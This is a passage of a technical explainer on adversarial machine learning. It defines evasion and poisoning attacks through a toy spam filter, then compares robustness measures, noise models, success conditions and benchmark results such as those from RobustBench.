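# Adversarial Risk and Robustness: Definitions for Test-Time Attacks and Their Extension to Training-Set Poisoning

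## What are test-time and training-time attacks?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learned systems under deliberate attack. Most of its theory concerns classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm produces the classifier from labelled examples, and the classifier then labels new inputs. An attacker can alter the examples before the training algorithm runs (a training-time attack, or poisoning) or alter an input to the finished classifier (a test-time attack, or evasion).

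### A small spam filter

Spam filtering is a typical learning task and an early example in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning*. A toy filter is enough to define the basic terms. Suppose that five yes-or-no features describe an email: the sender is unknown, the text mentions money, it contains a link, it is in capitals, and it has an attachment. Each email is then a string of five bits. For example, 11100 stands for an email from an unknown sender that mentions money and contains a link, but is not in capitals and has no attachment. The 32 possible strings are the inputs, also called instances. The label is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.

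The concept, c, is the function that gives every input its true label. In this example, an email is spam exactly when the sender is unknown and the text mentions money. The distribution, D, gives the probability of each input; here all 32 are equally likely. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies this kind of problem with n bits instead of five. Its concepts are monotone conjunctions, which are rules that require certain features to be present and ignore the rest.

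A learner is the training algorithm, and the function it returns is the hypothesis, h. Find-S, one of the learners that Diochnos and colleagues examine, starts by requiring every feature and drops each one that is missing from some positive example. If Find-S is trained on the spam emails 11101 and 11110 and the legitimate emails 00110, 10011 and 01000, it drops capitals and attachments, because each is missing from one of the spam emails. It keeps the link because both spam emails happened to contain one. The filter then blocks an email only if it has an unknown sender, a mention of money and a link.

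That filter is slightly wrong. The 0-1 loss of a hypothesis on an example is 1 if the predicted label differs from the true one and 0 otherwise. Its average over the distribution is the ordinary risk:

Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The filter misclassifies the four strings that begin with 110, which are spam without a link, so its risk is 4/32, or 12.5%. Those four strings are its error region.

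A distance, or metric, measures how large a change to an input is. For bit strings, the usual choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ, so 11100 and 11000 are at distance 1. For images, researchers often use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Two changes can be the same size under one metric and very different under another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each and turning one black pixel white both give a Euclidean distance of 1, but their Hamming distances are 10,000 and 1, respectively. An attacker's budget, b, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by the chosen metric.

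### PAC learning

Five examples left the toy filter with an avoidable error, and more would probably have removed it. Leslie Valiant made this precise in 1984 with the model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Fix a hypothesis class H, such as all conjunctions of the five features. A learner L is a PAC learner for H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some number of examples m is large enough that, whatever the distribution,

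Pr[Risk(L(S)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is a training set of m independent examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, call ε the accuracy parameter and δ the confidence parameter. The first limits how wrong the hypothesis may be. The second limits how often the learner may miss that standard because it drew an unlucky training set. For a finite class and a learner that fits all its examples, a standard calculation shows that (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ) examples suffice. There are 32 conjunctions of five features, so 65 examples are enough for a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. For infinite classes the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of the count. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and a class is PAC learnable exactly when this number is finite.

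The definition above assumes the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in H has zero risk. In the agnostic case, H may contain no such hypothesis. For example, if spam were mail from unknown senders that contains money talk, a link, or both, every conjunction would err on at least 12.5% of emails. An agnostic learner would only need to achieve a risk within ε of 12.5%.

A proper learner always returns a member of H, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote among members. For example, a majority vote among three one-feature filters gives the rule "at least two of these three features", which no conjunction can express. The distinction matters because several of the guarantees against corrupted data hold only for improper learners.

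### Changing the input

A spammer's email is 11100, and the toy filter blocks it. The spammer deletes the link and sends 11000, which is still spam, but the filter lets it through. The attack changed one bit of the email and left the training set and the hypothesis unchanged.

The first such attacks were also on spam filters. According to the encyclopedia article *Adversarial machine learning*, John Graham-Cumming showed in January 2004 that one learned filter could be used to find words that would get a message past another learned filter. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that inserting "good words" defeats linear spam filters.

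Test-time attacks gained wide attention through work on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, to an image x that would make a network give x + r a chosen wrong label l. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for a weight at which the network gave the label l. The method worked on every network and every sample they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

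Random noise was far less harmful. On handwritten digits, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51% correctly classified. A classifier can thus withstand typical changes and still fail on chosen ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) includes this distinction in its definition of adversarial examples, which are made with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

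### Changing the training data

The spammer could also leave the email unchanged and attack the learner through its training data. Suppose they can replace one of the five training examples. If they swap the legitimate email 01000 for the empty string 00000, falsely labeled "spam", Find-S drops every feature, because this supposed spam has none of them. The filter then blocks all mail. It is wrong on 24 of the 32 inputs, a risk of 75%, and its owner will probably switch it off. Until then, it still blocks the spammer's own email, 11100.

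The spammer can get that email, 11100, through with a different replacement, by replacing the training email 11110 with a second copy of 11101. Every spam example then has an attachment, so Find-S keeps that feature as a requirement for spam and lets through 11100, which has none. Overall risk rises only from 12.5% to 18.75%, and the new example is correctly labeled, so a check for false labels would not detect it.

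Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew this distinction in a taxonomy built around a network intrusion detector. Causative attacks influence the training data, while exploratory attacks probe or study the trained learner without influencing training. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by specificity, which ranges continuously from targeted attacks on a particular point or small set of points to indiscriminate attacks with a looser goal, such as getting any intrusion past the detector. Finally, it separates attacks on integrity, which let intrusions pass as normal, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. In these terms, blocking all mail is an indiscriminate causative attack on availability, and admitting 11100 is a targeted causative attack on integrity.

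For theory, the attacker's knowledge matters most. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) assumes that the adversary knows the test example on which the learner is meant to fail, but the learner does not. Non-targeted poisoning instead aims to increase the risk over the whole distribution. Barreno and colleagues had already noted that a targeted attack has to move the classifier's boundary past one point, so adding some randomness to the boundary's position should make the attack harder, though it also raises the base error rate.

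### Older models of corrupted data

Learning theorists had been studying non-targeted poisoning since the 1980s, under the name of noise. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced the model later called malicious noise. In this model, an adversary controls each training example with probability η, the noise rate, and can replace it with any input and any label. The adversary cannot choose which examples it controls, and the rest are honest.

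Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any class of interest, no learner can reach error ε under malicious noise unless the noise rate η is below ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, fewer than about one example in eleven may be bad, however much data and computing time the learner has. Their proof uses two possible worlds. Email u is spam in the first world and legitimate in the second, and email w is the reverse. In each world, the email that really is spam makes up a share ε of all spam, and the adversary uses the examples it controls to present the other email as spam. In the first world, the learner therefore finds u among its spam examples with probability (1 − η)ε and w with probability η. In the second world, these probabilities are swapped. They are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). The same method works for the legitimate examples, so the two worlds produce identical data and the learner can only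 guess which one it is in. As Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) observe, the argument depends on false labels and a carefully chosen distribution.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, gave the adversary more power. The adversary inspects the whole honest training set before choosing which examples to replace, and only the number of replacements is random, with an average of ηm. This doubles the best achievable error, to 2η. For example, if two candidate concepts disagree only on one input that makes up a share 2η of the distribution, the adversary can flip the label on half of its occurrences. Both labels are then equally likely under either concept, so a hypothesis that predicts one label is wrong on the full 2η under one of the two concepts. The paper also shows that any class of finite VC dimension can be learned to any error above 2η, though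 not always efficiently.

Choosing which examples to corrupt does not always help the adversary much. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first considers efficient learners that must handle every distribution. If one reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another reaches roughly ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. The gap can be arbitrarily large for learners that need to handle only one fixed distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any ratio r, some class is efficiently learnable with malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner gets even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r.

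The coin-toss argument applies to deterministic hypotheses. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) changed the known limits by analyzing hypotheses whose outputs can be random.

| Noise at rate η | Best error, deterministic hypothesis | Best error, randomized hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: a random share of examples | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty: a share the adversary picks | 2η | 1.5η for unknown distributions, η for a known one |
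| Nasty, but labels only | 2η | η |

Blanc also proved that learners restricted to members of the class or random mixtures of them cannot attain the randomized rates. The learners that do attain these rates are improper and mix majority votes.

All these bounds concern overall error. A filter that stays 98% accurate under nasty noise at a rate of 1% may still fail on any particular email an attacker chooses, because the attacker can corrupt the data differently for each target. Gao and colleagues describe their main attacker, who replaces up to b examples, as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise.

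This attacker also has a budget, which the Hamming distance can measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) treats a training set of m examples as a string of length m in which each letter is a labelled example. The spammer's two poisoned training sets are each at distance 1 from the original, just as 11000 is at distance 1 from 11100. For altered inputs, researchers usually report either the share of inputs on which an attacker with budget b can cause an error or the average budget needed to cause one. Both measures require a starting point, a distance and a test for success, and poisoning has all three. But poisoning also changes the hypothesis, which stays fixed throughout a test-time attack, and this raises the question of whether a measure built for altered inputs can be used for altered training sets.

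## How is a classifier's vulnerability to altered inputs measured?

As long as the hypothesis stays fixed, all the common measures of vulnerability rest on one quantity, the distance from an input to the nearest successful attack. This distance, r(x), is the robustness of the input x:

r(x) = inf{d(x, x′) : x′ is a successful attack on x},

where d is the metric and inf (infimum) means the greatest lower bound. If a nearest successful attack exists, r(x) is simply its distance. Researchers disagree about which altered inputs count as successes. The examples here require the hypothesis to misclassify x′, so r(x) is the distance from x to the error region, and an input that the hypothesis already gets wrong has a robustness of 0.

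The toy spam filter errs on exactly the strings that begin with 110, so r(x) is the number of places where the first three bits of x differ from 110. The spammer's email, 11100, has a robustness of 1. Of the 32 possible emails, 4 have a robustness of 0, 12 have 1, 12 have 2 and 4 have 3.

Adversarial risk at budget b is the share of inputs from which an attacker can reach an error within that budget:

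Risk_b(h) = Pr[r(x) ≤ b], with x drawn from D.

For the filter it is 12.5% at budget 0, which is the ordinary risk, then 50% at budget 1, 87.5% at budget 2 and 100% at budget 3. Average robustness is the mean distance:

Rob(h) = E[r(x)], with x drawn from D.

For the filter this is 48/32, or 1.5 bits. Diochnos and colleagues connect risk with an attacker who wants to raise the error probability, perhaps to 50%, using only small changes. They connect robustness with an attacker who wants the classifier to fail every time, and robustness is the average change that this takes. A defender therefore wants low risk and high robustness.

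### Worst-case changes and random changes

Average robustness is an average over inputs. The attacker still picks the most effective change for each input, so the changes are not random.

The difference is large even in the toy example. Suppose a transmission fault flips one randomly chosen bit in every email. A uniformly random email with a random bit flipped is still uniformly random, so the filter's error rate stays at 12.5%. An attacker who chooses which bit to flip, and may leave an email alone, raises the error rate to 50%. For example, only one of the five possible one-bit changes to 11100 causes an error, but the attacker can always choose that one.

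Some researchers measure the effect of random changes. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that the classifier still labels it correctly after a random perturbation, drawn from a stated distribution within a given radius. They argue that this measure is often more practical, because many applications only need the chance of failure to stay below an acceptable level. They compared 13 training methods on 229 models. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, usually improved resistance to both attacks and random noise. Methods designed for random noise kept more accuracy on unaltered inputs but protected less against attacks.

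Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, analyze an intermediate version of risk in which an input counts as attacked only if a random change within the radius alters the prediction with probability greater than p. This risk is never higher than the worst-case risk, and it is closest to it when p is 0 and the noise is uniform. Setting p above 0 excludes inputs whose only nearby errors are very rare.

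The vocabulary is not settled, and many papers use "robustness" for resistance to either deliberate attacks or unintended changes such as noise and blur. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a German standard calls the first "adversarial robustness" and the second "corruption robustness".

### Thresholds on distance and thresholds on error

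Every input counts toward average robustness, however far it is from an error. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, cared only about changes too small to affect how a person would classify an image. They measured a change by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and set a threshold ε of 20 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Their name for r(x) is pointwise robustness. They compare the new prediction with the old one and not with the truth, but their two statistics work with any success condition:

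Adversarial frequency: φ(h, ε) = Pr[r(x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial severity: μ(h, ε) = E[r(x) | r(x) ≤ ε]

Frequency is the same as adversarial risk with budget ε. Severity is the average distance r(x) over only the inputs on which an attack can succeed within ε. The name is misleading because a smaller severity is worse, since it means that successful attacks need less change to the input. To estimate both from a test set, one counts the inputs with r(x) ≤ ε and averages their distances. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, because a network with low frequency is robust most of the time. They use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies.

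Later papers have not always kept the condition in the definition of severity. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) cites Bastani and colleagues for "adversarial severity" but describes it as the expected minimum distance over all inputs, without the ε condition. That is average robustness, which can be several times larger than the original statistic for the same classifier.

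Mahloujifar and colleagues put the threshold on the error instead. Their target-error robustness is the least average change that raises the error to a chosen level ρ:

Rob_ρ(h) = inf E[1_S(x) · r(x)], over all sets S with Pr[x ∈ S] ≥ ρ.

Here 1_S(x) is 1 if x belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The attacker selects a set S that makes up at least a share ρ of the distribution, moves each input in S to an error and leaves the others unchanged. The average covers all inputs, and the unchanged ones contribute 0. To minimize this average, the attacker chooses the inputs closest to an error. If ρ is 1, the attacker has to move every input to an error, and the result is average robustness.

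A threshold on distance limits how far the attacker may move any one input, and the measure is how many inputs fail. A threshold on error sets how many inputs must fail, and the measure is the average distance the attacker must move inputs to reach that number, with no limit on how far any one of them moves.

Suppose a classifier has five equally likely inputs, at distances 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 6.5 from the nearest error. At a threshold of 1, the attacker can defeat three of the five, so the frequency is 0.6. The severity is the average of 0, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5. To reach an error of 60%, the attacker moves the same three inputs by a total of 1.5, which averages to a target-error robustness of 0.3 over all five inputs.

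| Threshold on distance | Frequency | Severity | Target-error robustness at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.7 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In each row, target-error robustness equals frequency times severity. Severity divides the total distance by the number of defeated inputs, target-error robustness divides the same total by the number of all inputs, and frequency is the ratio of the first number to the second. The equality holds for any distribution, provided that ρ is exactly the frequency at some threshold. If ρ falls between two such frequencies, the attacker has to exceed the target. Here each input accounts for 20% of the error, so reaching at least 50% requires the same total distance as reaching 60%.

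The last row gives the average robustness, which is 2. The most distant input contributes 1.3 of that. If that input were at distance 65, the average would rise to 13.7, but the first four rows would not change.

### When risk and average robustness disagree

Risk and average robustness can rank two classifiers in opposite orders, because distant inputs can dominate the average. Classifier A is the one above. Classifier B also gets one of the five inputs wrong without any attack, and its other four inputs are all at distance 1.5.

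| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the nearest error | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 6.5 | 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Adversarial risk at budget 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Adversarial risk at budget 1.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Average robustness | 2 | 1.2 |
| Severity at threshold 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Target-error robustness at ρ = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

B is much safer against an attacker with budget 1, but A has the higher average robustness. At a budget of 1.5, A also has the lower risk. Severity alone does not help compare them. B has the worst possible severity at threshold 1, but only because the single input within the threshold is the one it already misclassifies.

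The right measure depends on what limits the attacker. If changes must stay below a fixed size, for example to escape a human reviewer, the relevant measure is adversarial risk at that size, because the input far from any error raises A's average without protecting the three inputs near one. If larger changes are possible but harder for the attacker, an average is more informative. Target-error robustness is often the better average, since few attackers need to defeat every input. Plotting adversarial risk against the budget removes the need to choose, because the whole curve also determines the averages.

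### The worst loss within a ball

Training needs a quantity that an algorithm can reduce step by step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adapted one from robust optimization, a field that looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case. Let θ stand for the parameters of a network, y for the true label of x, L for the loss, and S for the set of allowed changes, such as all changes with an ℓ∞ norm of at most b. The training problem is then

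min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximum is the attack on one input, and the outer minimum is the search for a network that withstands such attacks. If L is the 0-1 loss, the expectation is the adversarial risk at budget b, which is the share of inputs for which some allowed change makes the network predict a label other than y, the original input's label.

In practice, L is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss varies smoothly, so an algorithm can follow its gradient. When a network chooses a wrong label, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Adversarial risk is therefore at most the expected worst loss divided by 0.69. However, a low risk does not guarantee a low loss. If a network gives the correct label a probability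 of 0.6 under every allowed change, it never errs, but its worst loss is 0.51 on every input. Counting successful attacks with a graded loss like this one requires choosing a threshold τ, and the same choice arises with poisoning.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a short way in the direction that increases the loss and brings it back into S whenever the total change grows too large. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10,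 a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

### Why the formal versions differ

The phrase "an error within distance b" sounds exact, but Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, identified four ways in which theorists had formalized it for two-class problems:

- An input counts if some error lies at a distance of at most b.
- An input counts if its infimum distance to the errors is at most b, as in the formula for Risk_b above.
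- The attacker uses a fixed rule that sends each input to one place, no more than b away, and the risk is the highest error rate that any such rule can achieve.
- The attacker replaces the whole distribution with another one that is reachable without moving any probability farther than b. Copies of the same input may then go to different places.

The first two definitions give different results when, for example, a classifier errs only on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and the attacker starts at −0.5 with a budget of 0.5. Every error is more than 0.5 away, so the attack fails, and the input does not count toward the risk under the first definition. But some errors are arbitrarily close to 0.5 away, so the infimum of the distances is 0.5, which is within the budget, and the input counts under the second definition. If all the data were at −0.5, the risk would be 0% under the first definition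 and 100% under the second. Average robustness would be 0.5 in both cases.

The other difficulty is that the risk can be undefined. In standard probability theory, some sets are too irregular to have a probability. Even if the error region has one, the set of all points within distance b of it may not. Pydi and Jog solve this by extending the class of sets that have probabilities. Morris and Murray avoid it by counting only errors at a distance strictly less than b, although the usual "at most b" has the advantage of reducing to ordinary risk when the budget is 0.

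Pydi and Jog prove that all four versions agree in Euclidean space if the data have a probability density, because the points where they differ then have probability zero. They also agree when there are finitely many possible inputs, such as five-bit emails or digital images of a fixed size. The distinctions matter for proofs about general spaces, but they do not explain why two laboratories report different figures for the same image classifier.

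### Attacks underestimate risk

Figures differ much more often because nobody can compute r(x) exactly for a large network. Evaluators run an attack and record the smallest successful change it finds. A smaller one may exist, so the result is an upper bound on r(x), and the measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk. Wang and colleagues explain that formal verification gives a lower bound on r(x) by proving that no change below some size succeeds.

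Bastani and colleagues showed that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. A network built from the usual piecewise linear units is exactly linear in a region around each input, and within that region a linear program can efficiently find the nearest input that gets a different label. On MNIST, this gave considerably more accurate distances than the method of Szegedy and colleagues. They then retrained a network on adversarial examples made with that older method. The new network was more robust than the original when measured with the older method but not when measured with the linear program, so it had learned to resist only the attack used in training. Testing a defense with that same attack can therefore show an improvement that a stronger attack would not.

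### How current benchmarks report robustness

RobustBench, the most widely used robustness benchmark for image classifiers, reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a fixed radius. This is 1 minus the measured adversarial risk. To make results comparable, RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on every model. It also accepts attacks designed for a particular model, and aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model.

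*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzes all 186 robust models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change.

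| Dataset and radius | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These figures include errors the models make without any attack. The best ImageNet model has a measured adversarial risk of 37.88%, but it misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered images, so the attack adds less than 17 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the attack adds about 30 points. Most models do far worse than the leaders. The average robust accuracy of the 98 models in the first category is 53.44%.

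Rows with different norms are also not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The lower risk in the second row is therefore partly due to a weaker attacker. However, the ℓ2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

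Reporting accuracy at a fixed radius is still the norm in late 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 4/255 and reports accuracy under both AutoAttack and PGD100, a longer version of PGD. Accuracy is always lower under AutoAttack, by 2 to 6 points for most models. The choice of attack can also change rankings. One wide residual network is more accurate than a small image transformer under PGD100 (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The AutoAttack gap is only seven images, so the two models are probably about equally robust.

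Other evaluators use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change instead of any success within a fixed radius. One run then gives a curve of estimated risk at every budget. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tuned the settings of such an attack to re-evaluate 12 robust models, and found smaller successful changes than before. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks by similar curves for the ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 (the total size of all the changes) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed) norms.

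In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used results from real models to argue against measuring robustness at a single radius. Nearly every model changed rank at radii other than the one RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm, 17 models moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, all ten moved by at least two. For each image, they kept the smallest change found by any attack in a large pool, then plotted robust accuracy against the radius. When the curve continues until accuracy reaches zero, the area under it is the model's average robustness, as estimated by those attacks.

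They also propose a score that doesn't require choosing a radius. At each budget, they compare a model's robust accuracy with the best achieved by any model in the comparison, and they measure the shortfall over the whole range of budgets. The score therefore depends on which other models are included, and it gives weight to budgets that a particular attacker may never have. If the attacker's limit is known, the model's robust accuracy at that limit is more informative.

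## When does an altered input count as an error?

In the examples so far, an attack succeeded only if the hypothesis misclassified the altered input x′. Checking this requires the true label of x′, which evaluators rarely have. RobustBench, for example, uses the original image's label instead.

### Three success conditions

Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in use by whether they compare the new prediction, h(x′), with the old prediction, the old true label or the new true label.

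| Condition | x′ is a success if | Agrees with the error-region condition if |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | h is right about x, and x′ has the same true label as x |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | x′ has the same true label as x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | (always) |

Each condition gives a different version of adversarial risk and average robustness. The name "corrupted instance" comes from a slightly different task, in which the classifier receives a damaged copy of an input and must give the original's true label.

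The two assumptions in the last column are that the original prediction is correct and that small changes preserve the true label. Both are reasonable for a typical attack on an image classifier, which starts from a correctly classified photograph and changes it so little that people still see the same object. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore treat the three conditions as equivalent in settings such as image classification. Neither assumption holds in general, but the second always holds in poisoning, which leaves the test input unchanged.

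Szegedy and colleagues, and later Bastani and colleagues, used the prediction-change condition. Mądry and colleagues' training problem uses the corrupted-instance condition, which is still common. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines an adversarial example as an altered input whose predicted label differs from the original input's true label. The error-region condition appears mostly in theoretical work.

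### A two-bit example

Suppose inputs have two bits and all four inputs are equally likely. The true label is the first bit, so c = x₁, but the hypothesis outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, so h = x₁ AND x₂. It is wrong only on 10. The last three columns give the distance from each input to the nearest input that counts as a success.

| Input | c | h | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
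|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The error-region and corrupted-instance averages are equal only by coincidence, because the two conditions disagree on half of the inputs. Flipping the first bit of 01 gives 11, where the hypothesis correctly answers 1. The change still counts as a successful attack under the corrupted-instance condition, because the label of 01 was 0. Flipping the first bit of 00 gives 10, where the hypothesis answers 0 but the correct label is 1. This mistake does not count under the corrupted-instance condition, because 0 was the correct label for 00.

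The prediction-change definition also gives an odd result at 10. The hypothesis is wrong at 10, and the nearest input where its prediction changes is 11, where it is right. The attacker therefore succeeds by moving to an input that is classified correctly. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the same problem and asks whether the misclassified original should count as the adversarial example of its correctly classified neighbor.

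At a budget of 1, the adversarial risk is 75% under all three conditions, but the one safe input is 01 under the error-region condition and 00 under the other two. Two evaluators using different conditions could therefore report the same risk but disagree about which inputs are vulnerable.

### The robustness of a perfect classifier

If h and c are the same function, the error region is empty, so the adversarial risk is 0 at every budget and the average robustness is infinite. The other two conditions give finite values.

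A perfect version of the toy spam filter blocks exactly those emails that have an unknown sender and mention money. If a spammer deletes the mention of money from 11100, this filter correctly lets the result through, since the email is no longer spam. Prediction change and corrupted instance both count this as a successful attack. Under either condition, the perfect filter has an average robustness of 1.25 bits. The flawed filter, which also requires a link, has a higher average robustness of 1.625 bits under prediction change and 1.5 under corrupted instance. Correcting the flawed filter's only mistake would therefore lower its measured robustness.

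*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. A parity function labels an input by whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. Even a perfect classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% at a budget of 1. Gourdeau and colleagues call this version of risk "constant in the ball", because a classifier avoids it only by giving one answer for the whole ball of inputs within the budget. They call the error-region version "exact in the ball". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that the two differ most when the attacker may change the whole input. The classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk then always gives the same answer, while the one with the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk is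 the true labeling function.

Corrupted-instance risk can also be too low. If every incoming email is 11100 and a filter blocks all mail, no one-bit change alters the filter's output, so the corrupted-instance risk at budget 1 is 0%. But deleting the mention of money produces a legitimate email that the filter still blocks, so the error-region risk is 100%.

### Long rules look robust

These examples are small enough to seem contrived. Diochnos and colleagues examined how far the definitions diverge for hypotheses that standard algorithms actually learn. They used monotone conjunctions over n uniformly random bits. Let |h| and |c| be the numbers of features that the hypothesis and the concept require. They proved the following values and bounds for average robustness:

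- Prediction change: exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).
- Corrupted instance: between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.
- Error region: infinite if h = c, and otherwise between one sixteenth of the smaller of |h| and |c|, and the smaller of the two plus 1.

The first formula is the average number of features the attacker has to switch. To change the output from 0 to 1, the attacker has to switch on every required feature that the input lacks, which is half of them on average. If the input has them all, which happens with probability 2^(−|h|), the attacker has to switch one off, which adds the small extra term. The corrupted-instance value is similar because most inputs have the true label 0, so the attacker usually has to make the hypothesis output 1 here too.

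To reach the error region, the attacker only has to make the learned rule and the true rule disagree by satisfying just one of them. How much the input must change therefore depends on the shorter rule. A learner that returns a much longer rule than the true one will look robust under the first two conditions but fragile under the third.

Find-S is such a learner. Diochnos and colleagues ran it with 100 features on true rules of 30 different sizes. For each size they made 500 runs, each with a new random target and 7,232 fresh training examples, the number that guarantees a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They then estimated each learned hypothesis's robustness on 10,000 random inputs. For rules of up to eight features, Find-S always recovered the target exactly, so error-region robustness was infinite. For rules of 20 features or more (except the rule with all 100, which is Find-S's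 starting hypothesis), prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50. Error-region robustness was about half the number of features in the true rule, or roughly 10 for a rule of 20 features.

Find-S almost certainly received no positive examples. A random input satisfies a 20-feature rule about once in a million times, so the chance of even one positive example among 7,232 is below 1%. Without positive examples to rule features out, Find-S kept all 100, and its hypothesis output 0 on practically every input, which was wrong only about once in a million times. An attacker must switch on about 50 missing features to make this hypothesis output 1, but only the true rule's missing features, about 10, to make it wrong, because the input is then positive and the hypothesis still outputs 0. A robustness of 50 would therefore be badly misleading. As a spam filter, this hypothesis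 would block practically nothing, and about ten changes would turn a typical email into spam that it missed.

The size of the gap depends on the learner. Diochnos and colleagues also tested the swapping algorithm, a local search from Valiant's work on evolution as a form of learning. At this accuracy, it returns rules of at most eight features. When the true rule had 20 or more features, the learned rule was therefore shorter, and the three measures gave nearly the same values.

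### Measuring without the true label

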